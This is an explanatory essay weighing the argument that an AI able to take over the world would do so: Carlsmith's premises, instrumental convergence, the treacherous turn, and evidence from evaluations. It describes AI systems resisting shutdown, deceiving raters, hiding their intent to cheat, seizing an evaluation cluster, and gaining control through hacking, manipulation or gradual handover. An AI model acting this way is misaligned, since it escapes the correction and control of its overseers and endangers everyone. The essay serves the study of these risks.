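# Whether an AI able to seize control of the world would do so, and what would become of its creators

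## What the claim says and how the argument for it runs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world and no person or government can stop them. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed the possibility since the early 1950s. Much of the dispute is about the claim that an AI system able to take over would do so, and that everyone would be worse off as a result, including its creators. The creators are the company or state that builds the system, with its leaders and staff. According to the default argument, which is the reasoning behind this claim, such a system will take over unless something specific prevents it.

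### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a usable test for takeover in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano and Wiblin published the transcript. Under this test, AI systems have taken over if they pursue goals and determine what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and if anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military.

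Christiano's test is hard to meet. A company that cannot work without its software does not meet it, because a government could still order the software to be turned off. A dictator who rules through obedient machines does not meet it either, because one person can still stop them, even if that does little to help everyone else. Looser definitions are easier to meet, and the difference is easy to miss. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) described systems that have overpowered governments and make the decisions in "a domain where humans previously had control". Systems that controlled one country's electricity grid against its government's will might fit that description, even though the rest of the world could still act against them. Christiano's test does not depend on speed, so a slow transfer of decisions also counts as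 takeover if nobody can reverse it at the end.

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human control over humanity's future, whether or not people die. A takeover that people undid after ten years would not count. The campaign group PauseAI therefore needs permanence as a separate premise in its *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, which also grants that a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Extinction, the death of all people, is a further step. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, and regards the end of human self-determination as terrible even if nobody does. Evidence that a ruling AI would spare people therefore affects the probability of extinction but not the probability of takeover.

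### Goals, and how training produces them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. "Wants" need not imply feelings here. It means that the agent picks actions because they tend to bring something about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anyone has a drive to fill them out, but people with very different lives do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

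Developers do not write final goals directly into a modern AI model. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers that does nothing useful. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, human raters or automatic checks score the results, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, but they have to observe the model to find out what tendencies the training has produced.

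A system is misaligned if it has goals that its creators did not intend and would not want. In a talk at Harvard in 2022, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith distinguished this from incompetence by comparing an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals the firm's money in some clever way. Only the second is misaligned. He described two ways training could produce misalignment. First, the score may be a poor proxy for what the creators want, so that a system trained to earn ten out of ten from a human rater learns to deceive the rater. Second, the score may be sound, but the system may still acquire some other goal that happened to go with high scores in training. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting food, sex and status, and using condoms. Both cases show that a good score in training is compatible with more than one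 goal, though not how far a particular model's goals have strayed.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means, and a system could have a great deal of this skill while caring about nothing except the decimals of pi. If the thesis is correct, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a system would recognize its goals as mistaken and adopt better ones. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, and the probability of a bad one depends on the training. Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, that values human welfare.

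### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, reached the conclusion decades before anyone had worked out the argument. In his 1951 radio talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he reasoned that machines able to learn would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. He did not explain why a machine would want control. It is also unclear whether he meant this as a warning. Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's BBC broadcasts of that year, thinks Turing had utopian hopes and believed learning machines would help distribute power.

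The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) supplied the argument's account of motive in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings the following year. He argued that harmless goals do not make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals from interference, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and held that they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". A chess program, for example, would tend to resist being switched off, without any hostility to people, if it could work out that it wins more games when switched on.

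Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power. This thesis and orthogonality together form the core of the default argument. The AI that calculates pi would gain from more computers, and it has no reason of its own to leave people the land and energy they live on. People might also switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Bostrom attached conditions that later retellings tend to omit. An agent that cannot acquire resources easily, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may find expansion not worthwhile.

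Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a premise about ability to the earlier argument about motive. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* (2017), by the philosopher Gregor Betz, reconstructs this premise as the claim that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Bostrom concludes from this premise and the two earlier theses that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

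In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, Bostrom argues that developers' tests could miss bad goals because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A weak system with bad goals does best by cooperating, since its developers would otherwise correct or delete it. It cooperates better as it gets smarter, then stops once it is strong enough. The turn doesn't require an advance plan. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy, and which for years can do so only by giving good answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. The example limits how much good behavior in tests can prove, but such behavior isn't evidence of bad goals, because a well-aligned system would pass the same tests.

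Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its starkest form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. They reason that developers train these systems without understanding what they have made, so the system ends up with preferences that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such preferences would find better uses for the planet's matter and energy than keeping people alive. People would lose the conflict without getting a second attempt, and the builders would die with everyone else. A year later, Christiano defends a weaker claim that the risk is high, something like a coin flip if developers proceed in the fastest and easiest way, and he leaves open that people survive.

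### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument has several steps, and people who disagree about it often talk past each other because they have not said which step they dispute. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the steps explicit. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how power over people would affect those plans. He set 2070 as the horizon, so that many readers would live to see the matter settled, and made each premise conditional on the ones before it. The short names in the table come from the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

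| Premise | In plain words | What a critic denies by rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | By 2070 people will be able to build such systems at a bearable cost. | That a system could take over |
| 2. Incentives | People will have strong reasons to build and use them. | That a system could take over, since nobody would build one |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways in actual use are much harder to build than systems that do, yet look attractive enough to release. | That a system would take over |
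| 4. Power-seeking | Some released systems will seek power in unintended ways, and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more. | That a system would take over |
| 5. Disempowerment | Such power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has lost power for good. | That a system could take over, against people who resist |
| 6. Catastrophe | This loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential. | That it would be bad |

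Critics give three independent reasons to doubt that an AI could seize control of the world. Some hold that building a machine that capable is technically infeasible. Others expect companies to settle for specialised tools that make no long-range plans of their own. A third group accepts that dangerous agents will exist but trusts society to notice and correct early failures. Carlsmith takes this last hope seriously, though he points to climate change as a case where knowing about a problem has not been enough to fix it.

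Doubts about whether the system would seize control concern its motives and its creators' control over them. A critic may think alignment is no harder than other engineering problems, or may grant that power is useful but deny that a system would pursue it whatever the consequences, as Thorstad does when he asks for proof of what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. Another doubt is commercial, since nobody would keep buying a cleaning robot that killed the cat in every home. Carlsmith, who uses this example himself, replies that a system might hide its faults until after release, or that a company in a race might accept a risk that falls mostly on others.

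Few critics rely on denying that the outcome would be bad, although philosophers have offered reasons to deny it. Thorstad lists three: the world loses nothing if future people never exist, those people might have suffered, and whatever replaces humanity might be wiser. These reasons all concern the distant future, and none gives living people, including the AI's creators, a reason to be indifferent to being killed or ruled.

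Carlsmith's argument also differs slightly from the claim that a system able to take over would do so. He needs only that some systems seek power, and they may succeed together where none could alone. He observes that no single human took over from the chimpanzees, but humans as a whole now dominate them. His conclusion could therefore be true even if most systems able to take over would refrain. If nobody ever builds such a system, his conclusion could be false even though the claim is true. He put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

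### "Would if it could" and "will"

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, campaign to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. PauseAI likewise ends its case for the near-certainty of takeover with a plea not to build one. Someone can accept that whole case and still expect no takeover, because they think governments will prohibit the systems or the technology will stall. An essay in Quillette (2024) grants that doom seems highly likely if one accepts Bostrom's premises, but disputes them.

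Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a system able to take over would do so, and a 10 per cent chance that anyone will build such a system by 2040. The chance of a takeover by 2040 is then 8 per cent. The objection that present systems are too weak to take over is a reason to lower the 10 per cent figure, but it has no bearing on what systems would do if they became strong enough. Equally, even a persuasive argument for the 80 per cent figure does not show that a takeover is coming.

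PauseAI tries to close the gap by appealing to the number of systems. It argues that not every superintelligence need attempt a takeover, because it only has to happen once. If each of a hundred able systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of making the attempt, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. But copies of one model are not independent. If all hundred share a single disposition, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this disposition leads to an attempt, the overall chance stays at 1 per cent. The step from "would" to "will" therefore depends here on how alike the systems are, which PauseAI does not address.

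### Two senses of "default"

Omohundro's claim that drives will be present unless someone counteracts them is a prediction about the default, meaning what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. The usefulness of power for so many goals supports this prediction, as does the way developers now train their systems. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can confidently do so, and that complete control requires blocking human control. He knows of several remedies, such as training a system to imitate people or to care only about the near future, but they appear to make it less capable, so a developer who makes no special effort will presumably skip them.

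The prediction's weak point is the phrase "special effort". Companies already spend money on making their models obedient, partly because a disobedient model is a poor product, and it is hard to say how much of that work counts as special effort. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies to a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can, and he expects the actual world to do better. The default outcome is therefore not a forecast of the actual outcome, which also depends on what people do about the risk.

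The other sense of "default" is a rule about the burden of proof, that nobody should trust a system with the means to take over until someone has shown that it is safe. Bostrom's 2012 conclusions lean this way. He writes of what "we cannot blithely assume" about a superintelligence, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction of what it will do. Carlsmith comes close to stating the rule when he compares advanced AI with an engineered virus that would kill everyone if it escaped. He says that no existing laboratory is secure enough for such a virus, and that the same may be true of AI.

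The argument for the rule is that a takeover could not be undone. After a plane crash, engineers study the wreck and improve the next plane, but a takeover would leave nobody in a position to improve anything. Critics can fairly ask what would count as showing safety. If good conduct under test proves little, for the reason Bostrom gave, a strict reading of the rule might forbid every advanced system forever, along with the medicine and wealth such systems would have brought. A careless country might also overtake a careful one that obeyed the rule. And the rule assigns the burden of proof without providing evidence about the systems themselves, so we cannot conclude that a system is dangerous just because nobody has shown it to be safe.

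Evidence can therefore show that the prediction is wrong without undermining the rule. Suppose years of research persuaded everyone that a system able to take over had a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The prediction would be wrong, since in 49 cases out of 50 the system would not take over. But no aviation authority would license an aircraft with a one in fifty chance of crashing on its first flight, and an aircraft carries only a few hundred people. If the takeover killed all eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of it would mean 160 million expected deaths. A critic of the rule needs evidence that people could recover from a failure, that the chance is several orders of magnitude lower, or that the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

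## Deciding whether any AI system could seize control

The claim about an AI able to seize control matters in practice only if someone could build one. Nobody has yet, so a reader has to judge from what present systems can do, how fast they are improving, and whether more ability of the same kind would ever be enough to take control.

### What such a system would need

Under Christiano's test, the people who want to stop the system have to fail, so what matters is its strength relative to theirs. The easiest advantages to picture are numbers and speed. According to BetaKit, Christiano said in his second lecture that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. A person in a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year, while a program can run for all 8,760. If the program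 also works ten times as fast as a person, one copy does the work of about 44 people. Even a million copies would do the work of about 44 million people, roughly twice the workforce of Canada.

An AI system's labour alone would not give it control, because the people who own its computers could switch them off. If it were skilled at hacking and persuasion, it could use computers, money and information that nobody had given it, and get people to act on its behalf or leave it running. It would also need some hold over the physical world, through weapons, robots or industry. Without that, it could do enormous damage and still lose, since it depends on power stations and chip factories that people operate. The routes to control that Christiano lists are cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons, and the capture of robots and other infrastructure.

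The system also has to judge its chances of success well enough to act on them. An overconfident system would try too early, fail, and warn everyone, while an underconfident one might never try, even if it would have won. It has no data on past takeovers, though it could learn a good deal from how easily it gets its way in smaller matters.

### Force, copies and gradual handover

Developers run many copies of a model at once, and the copies can divide up work. In a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents that OpenAI was testing ended up taking over the cluster of computers that ran their evaluation (Christiano, 2026, introduction to the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). An evaluator who tests only one copy may therefore underestimate the model. But a group also has weaknesses, because its members must communicate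 and keep to a common plan, and people may be able to read their messages.

People could also hand over control step by step. A company might let AI systems run its purchasing and then its finances, and an army might let them choose targets because the enemy does. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist joining the Harvard Kennedy School, considers gradual disempowerment the main scenario and worries relatively little about a rogue superintelligence causing extinction. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he fears a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI will enfeeble the public. By Christiano's test, this would become a takeover only if the heads of those companies also lost control of the systems.

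An AI system needs much less capability to be handed control than to take it by force. It only has to be so useful that people would lose too much by refusing it, and Christiano points out that holding back is also risky when other companies and countries do not. Handover also makes force easier, because a system that already runs factories and power grids with permission has less left to seize. Showing that no AI could defeat an army from inside a data centre therefore addresses only part of the premise.

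### What evaluators have found

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official scientific view. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. AI Governance Tracker's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports their finding that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a full risk of loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. The experts also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests more likely to miss dangerous capabilities.

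Evaluators have since found more of the abilities an AI would need to seize control. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code (Matt Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026). The model did this unprompted, which is relevant to motive, but the episode also shows a model combining deception with hacking.

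The most detailed evidence since February is about how fast AI is improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But human researchers still directed the work. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

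Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and both organisations remain quite uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. None of this work measures an AI's overall ability to take over. Researchers are still developing methods for that, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

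The February finding describes a limit that may not last. Someone who cited it in November as a reason for calm was relying on a description at least nine months old. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI progresses about as much in nine months as it used to in 17. Christiano reminded reporters that a decade ago AI could not string together a sentence, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

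Some limits on AI systems may last, so it helps to ask what causes a particular limit and whether anyone has a plausible way to remove it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He repeats the point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) but still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he does not think models will lack these abilities for long.

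### Christiano's case for the next few years

At a workshop in February 2023, Christiano warned that his talk on takeover was "a little bit on the crazier end" (*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, 2023). By November 2026 he was telling the public in Toronto that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down. He had in mind systems that humans would have very little chance of controlling or competing with.

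Christiano says that in October 2026 AI fuelled a surge of mathematical advances that surpassed those of the previous decade. He thinks machine learning research is similar enough for the same to happen there, and the companies are putting far more money and attention into it than into mathematics. AI systems would then help to build better AI systems, which would do the next round of research faster. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Christiano thinks it could fit ten years of progress into one. METR's figures matter to him because he would expect the pace to double early in such a loop.

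But mathematics may be a misleading guide. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas a machine learning researcher may have to pay for a long training run to find out whether an idea works. Christiano grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but its study covers one company over roughly a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the report was what one would have expected, since the internal data matched the existing trend and what employees had been saying. The study makes the doubling more credible but doesn't show that another will follow. Christiano also says he has no quantitative model behind his numbers.

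### Superintelligence as a confused or distant idea

Some critics think it is unclear what is being forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines overtake humans. Milton Mueller, a technology policy scholar at Georgia Tech, has argued in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that people who fear artificial general intelligence do not agree on what it is.

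Critics are right that "intelligence" is a vague word, and an argument that relied on a machine's position on a single scale of it would be weak. But the premise that an AI could seize control can be stated without it. Carlsmith's version refers to systems that excel at tasks that bring power, and a system could meet that description while being worse than a child at some other things. Evaluators don't have to settle what intelligence is to test whether a system can break into a well-defended network.

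The objection that such systems are distant is a claim about dates, on which researchers disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, Patel's other guest, put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and for 2027 he expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is far short of running an industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. But even Erdil, the more sceptical of Patel's guests, thinks the early date too likely to ignore, and none of the three gives a reason why such systems could never exist.

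### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's more important objection is that intelligence and power are different. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better technology and institutions. On this view, people who use AI become more powerful along with it, and a clever system has little power until somebody grants it some. Mueller likewise stresses that a machine would need robots, energy and infrastructure before it could threaten anyone. Casper also thinks the ceiling on intelligence might not be that high.

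These critics are right that greater intelligence doesn't make a system able to do everything. The best chess program cannot save a lone king against a king and queen if its opponent knows the standard method. Speed has limits too. Suppose a robot factory takes 24 months to complete, with 12 for design and 12 for pouring concrete and installing machines. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than the designers would cut the design time to about four days, but construction would still take a year. Anthropic may be an example. Staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models improved less than twice as fast as before. The comparison is rough, because people often overrate their own productivity and the best model was new, but the result is what one would expect if faster work leaves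 other delays in place.

Defenders of the premise can accept all this and reply that a system need not start from nothing. It could take over an existing factory, or the owners could install it in one. In Patel's interview, Christiano also says that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have the abilities it needs to defeat human control, partly because a superintelligence would learn well from experience in the real world. And the argument that AI strengthens people along with itself assumes that the AI does what they ask. If a general relies on a misaligned system for intelligence reports, the system's skill makes him weaker.

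The objection is therefore strongest against a sudden takeover by a system with little access, and hardly applies to a system that people have spent years connecting to their industry and armed forces. The critics' advice is useful even to those who disagree with them, because if power comes from access, people can limit it by deciding what the systems can access.

### Human responses to early failures

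Critics such as Zack Korman expect early failures to bring a human response before anything irreversible happens. The odds against a long plan give this some support. If a takeover takes ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan works about 35 per cent of the time, and an attempt that fails halfway may alert everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, said in a panel discussion reported by Egan that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. That is true of a single break-in, but a system attempting a takeover also has something to lose from each failure, at least until it is too strong to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations want to see a system work reliably where little is at stake before they trust it with more.

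The example overstates the defenders' advantage, though, because a system can repeat any step whose failure nobody notices. Early failures come mostly from systems that misjudge their chances, so developers who correct only the failures they catch could end up with systems that are better at waiting until they are likely to succeed.

People must then agree to act. The incidents of 2026 tested this modestly. Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not. So failures do bring a response, though not necessarily a united one. Christiano expects that it will be hard to agree on a shutdown, especially if AI systems can disrupt coordination. He also told Patel that a developer who paused might have its model stolen, and a less careful rival would then have it. There is most hope for a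 human response when failures are visible, happen well before the systems are dangerous, and affect countries that can cooperate.

### Rival AIs as a check

Another objection is that no single system could take over, even if AI becomes very capable. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who now co-hosts a podcast on AI, made this case in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. But he regards AI as a "multiplayer game", in which somebody has to pay for every data centre and the market prevents any one system from gaining control of the future.

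This check works only while the rivals stay close. If one company is six months behind another and the leader fits ten years of ordinary progress into one, the gap grows to five years' worth of progress. The rival may still have enough computers and allies to resist, but its owners could no longer assume their system matched the leader's. The check would be much stronger if progress were slow and even. Theft would also narrow the gap, but by Christiano's reasoning it would take away the developers' freedom to slow down.

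The harder problem is that a balance of power among AI systems need not include people. Carlsmith's remark about chimpanzees applies here, since humans have fought one another throughout history without giving chimpanzees any say. Misaligned systems of equal strength could hold each other in check for centuries or agree to divide the world between them. Rivalry protects people only if at least one strong system reliably takes their side. But companies train their models by similar methods, so a fault in one may well be present in its rivals.

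## Deciding whether its goals would be served by power

A system that could take over would have a motive to do so only if power helped it get something it wants. Instrumental convergence suggests that power usually would help, but an agent may still decline to seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To judge whether power would serve a system, we need to know what kind of agent it is and what else training has led it to want.

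### Carlsmith's conditions

In 2024 Carlsmith listed the properties an AI system would need before it could rationally try to take over. It must be able to plan by working out where different actions would lead, and its plans must drive its behaviour. It must also carry those plans through, which people often fail to do, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day. And it must consider takeover as an option, which requires knowing enough about the world to see how it could gain power and what it could do with it.

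The remaining conditions concern what the system wants. It must care about outcomes in the world, not only about how it behaves. A system that wants a company to make money might gain from owning a power station, but one that cares only about never stating a falsehood would not. The outcome needn't be a final goal. Carlsmith imagines a system that wants only to act as some ideal judge would approve. If that judge would tell it to bring about some outcome, power may help it do so.

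The system's goals must also extend far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and then serve them. Carlsmith's example is an agent that must fetch coffee within the next five minutes. A takeover that took longer than that wouldn't help it get the coffee, so it would have no reason to start one, even if it knew exactly how to seize control by the end of the month. The argument fails if even one condition is missing, however well the system meets the rest.

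This obstacle may not last, though, because how far ahead a system must care depends on how quickly it could take over. Suppose an AI cares only about a company's profits up to 31 December. If a takeover would need two years to succeed and produce benefits, the AI has no motive to attempt one. If a more capable successor with the same goal would need three months, it has a motive from January until the end of September. Customers also dislike rigid deadlines. Most people would wait another minute for much better coffee, and few investors who care about the next twelve months are indifferent to the thirteenth. Carlsmith still considers this part of the classic argument weak. Business tasks give developers a reason to build systems that care about the next year or so, but many versions of the argument assume a system that cares about the whole future of the universe.

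The case for the other conditions is stronger, because people want AI systems that meet them. An assistant that can run a company, or design an experiment and carry it out, has to plan, persist and care about results. Its developers could try to keep it from considering takeover, but a system that capable would probably understand how power could serve its goals. It might at first want only a little more computing time, or a slightly better chance of staying switched on, and plan a takeover later. Even if a system meets every condition, takeover is only potentially useful to it. Whether takeover is its best option depends on the odds of success and the alternatives, which Carlsmith analyses separately.

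### How training could produce goals that power serves

Power would help with most imaginable goals, but developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but it would be a fallacy to conclude from this that a particular car probably won't work. The default argument therefore needs an explanation of how training meant to select good goals could select bad ones.

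The reward may not match what the developers meant. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, which learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. A programmer who sees this can correct the reward. When the reward depends on human judges, their mistakes are harder to correct because the judges don't know they are making them.

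Holden Karnofsky works through such a case in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on the blog Cold Takes. A judge rewards the answers he thinks correct, and a model could earn high marks either by answering honestly or by working out what the judge believes and telling him that. Suppose the judge is right about 950 questions out of 1,000. A model that knows the truth and always tells it scores 950, while a model that tells the judge what he believes scores 1,000. Training favours whatever scores higher, so in the long run it favours the second model.

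With a gap that small, training might still produce honesty if honesty happened to be the easier rule to learn. But judges will make more mistakes as the questions get harder. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says the difficulty is that people can check a weaker system's work directly but have no way to get the correct answers they would need to grade a system smarter than they are. Christiano told Patel that better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

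Goals can also go wrong even when the rewards are right. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the goal of collecting keys. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. In *Training for Alignment*, the MIT economists Eric Gao and Alexander Wolitzky (2026) model how training in some situations affects behaviour in others. Their agent starts with a bias, and a trainer prescribes its actions in certain situations. The agent then settles on a new bias that minimises a weighted average of its losses, as measured by the old bias and by the new one. In situations where it has had no training, it does what the new bias favours.

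The best training in this model over-corrects. If training moves a bias only halfway to its target, for example, the trainer has to aim for minus 10 to bring a bias of 10 to zero. To do this, the trainer has to know something about which biases the agent could have. If any pattern of bias is possible, training has no benefit outside the trained situations. This matters for takeover because developers cannot train a model on a real opportunity to seize the world, so they have to rely on what it has learned elsewhere.

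According to MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), Christiano told his Toronto audience that developers keep the models that learn to maximise their score, and that punishing a model for cheating teaches it to cheat more carefully. Training can only penalise cheating that somebody detects, so it discourages clumsy cheating but not skilful cheating. Wiblin, introducing the lectures, says more cautiously that punishment sometimes has this effect. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes one such case, an OpenAI experiment in which a model that lost marks for stating an intention to cheat stopped stating it but kept cheating.

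Pursuing a high score gives a system a reason to seek power over the people who might notice its cheating and lower the score. Christiano said such systems would prefer people to be distracted, or fewer of them to be paying attention, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). Cohen's agent, which maximises its long-term reward, has reason to go further and control the reward itself.

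"Long-term" matters here because a model that wants only a high score on a ten-minute task would, like the agent fetching coffee, have little use for power. This protection weakens as companies train models on tasks that last for weeks or months. Cohen's proposal to make systems short-sighted would preserve it. Cohen also proposes making systems pessimistic, so that they expect the worst from actions whose results they can't predict. Such a system would judge a takeover not worth the risk.

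Researchers dispute whether training on rewards makes a model want reward. The interviewer in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* objects that the training algorithm strengthens whatever inside the model led to a high score, which could be a desire for the score but could also be a desire to please the user, an interest in the task or a habit. Similarly, a woman who became a doctor because her parents praised her marks may now care about her patients and no longer think about marks. Power would be very useful to a system that wanted its score above all, but much less useful to one that had only formed good working habits.

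The effort developers make also matters. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* assumes that companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day but are not especially vigilant about takeover. Its argument therefore does not cover a company that looks specifically for score-seeking and deception.

### Leaning towards a goal without maximising it

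The argument so far assumes that a system takes every opportunity to advance its goals. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that it need not. She agrees that a perfect maximiser, which always does whatever scores best on a single measure of value, would usually have an interest in controlling everything. But the calculations are too hard for any physical system, so no real agent is a perfect maximiser. Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat and moves through one that intelligently controls the windows to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, paying for research and building a mining empire. A system can reliably work towards a result in ordinary circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about.

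She imagines a housekeeping machine built from a huge number of reflexes, each of which determines what it does in one situation. It would keep the house tidy, but it would not search for strange new ways of doing so, and nothing in its design would make it more single-minded over time. Cleverer systems could be similar. An AI might forecast demand and make strategic plans for Walmart because someone trying to make Walmart profitable would do those things, without going on to build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

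The usual reply is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose money. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with. An intelligent agent would notice the waste and make its preferences more consistent until it resembled a maximiser. Grace accepts that agents face some pressure to become consistent but doubts that it must turn them into maximisers. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. Experiments are needed to find out how fast real systems become consistent and how consistent they would have to be to cause a disaster.

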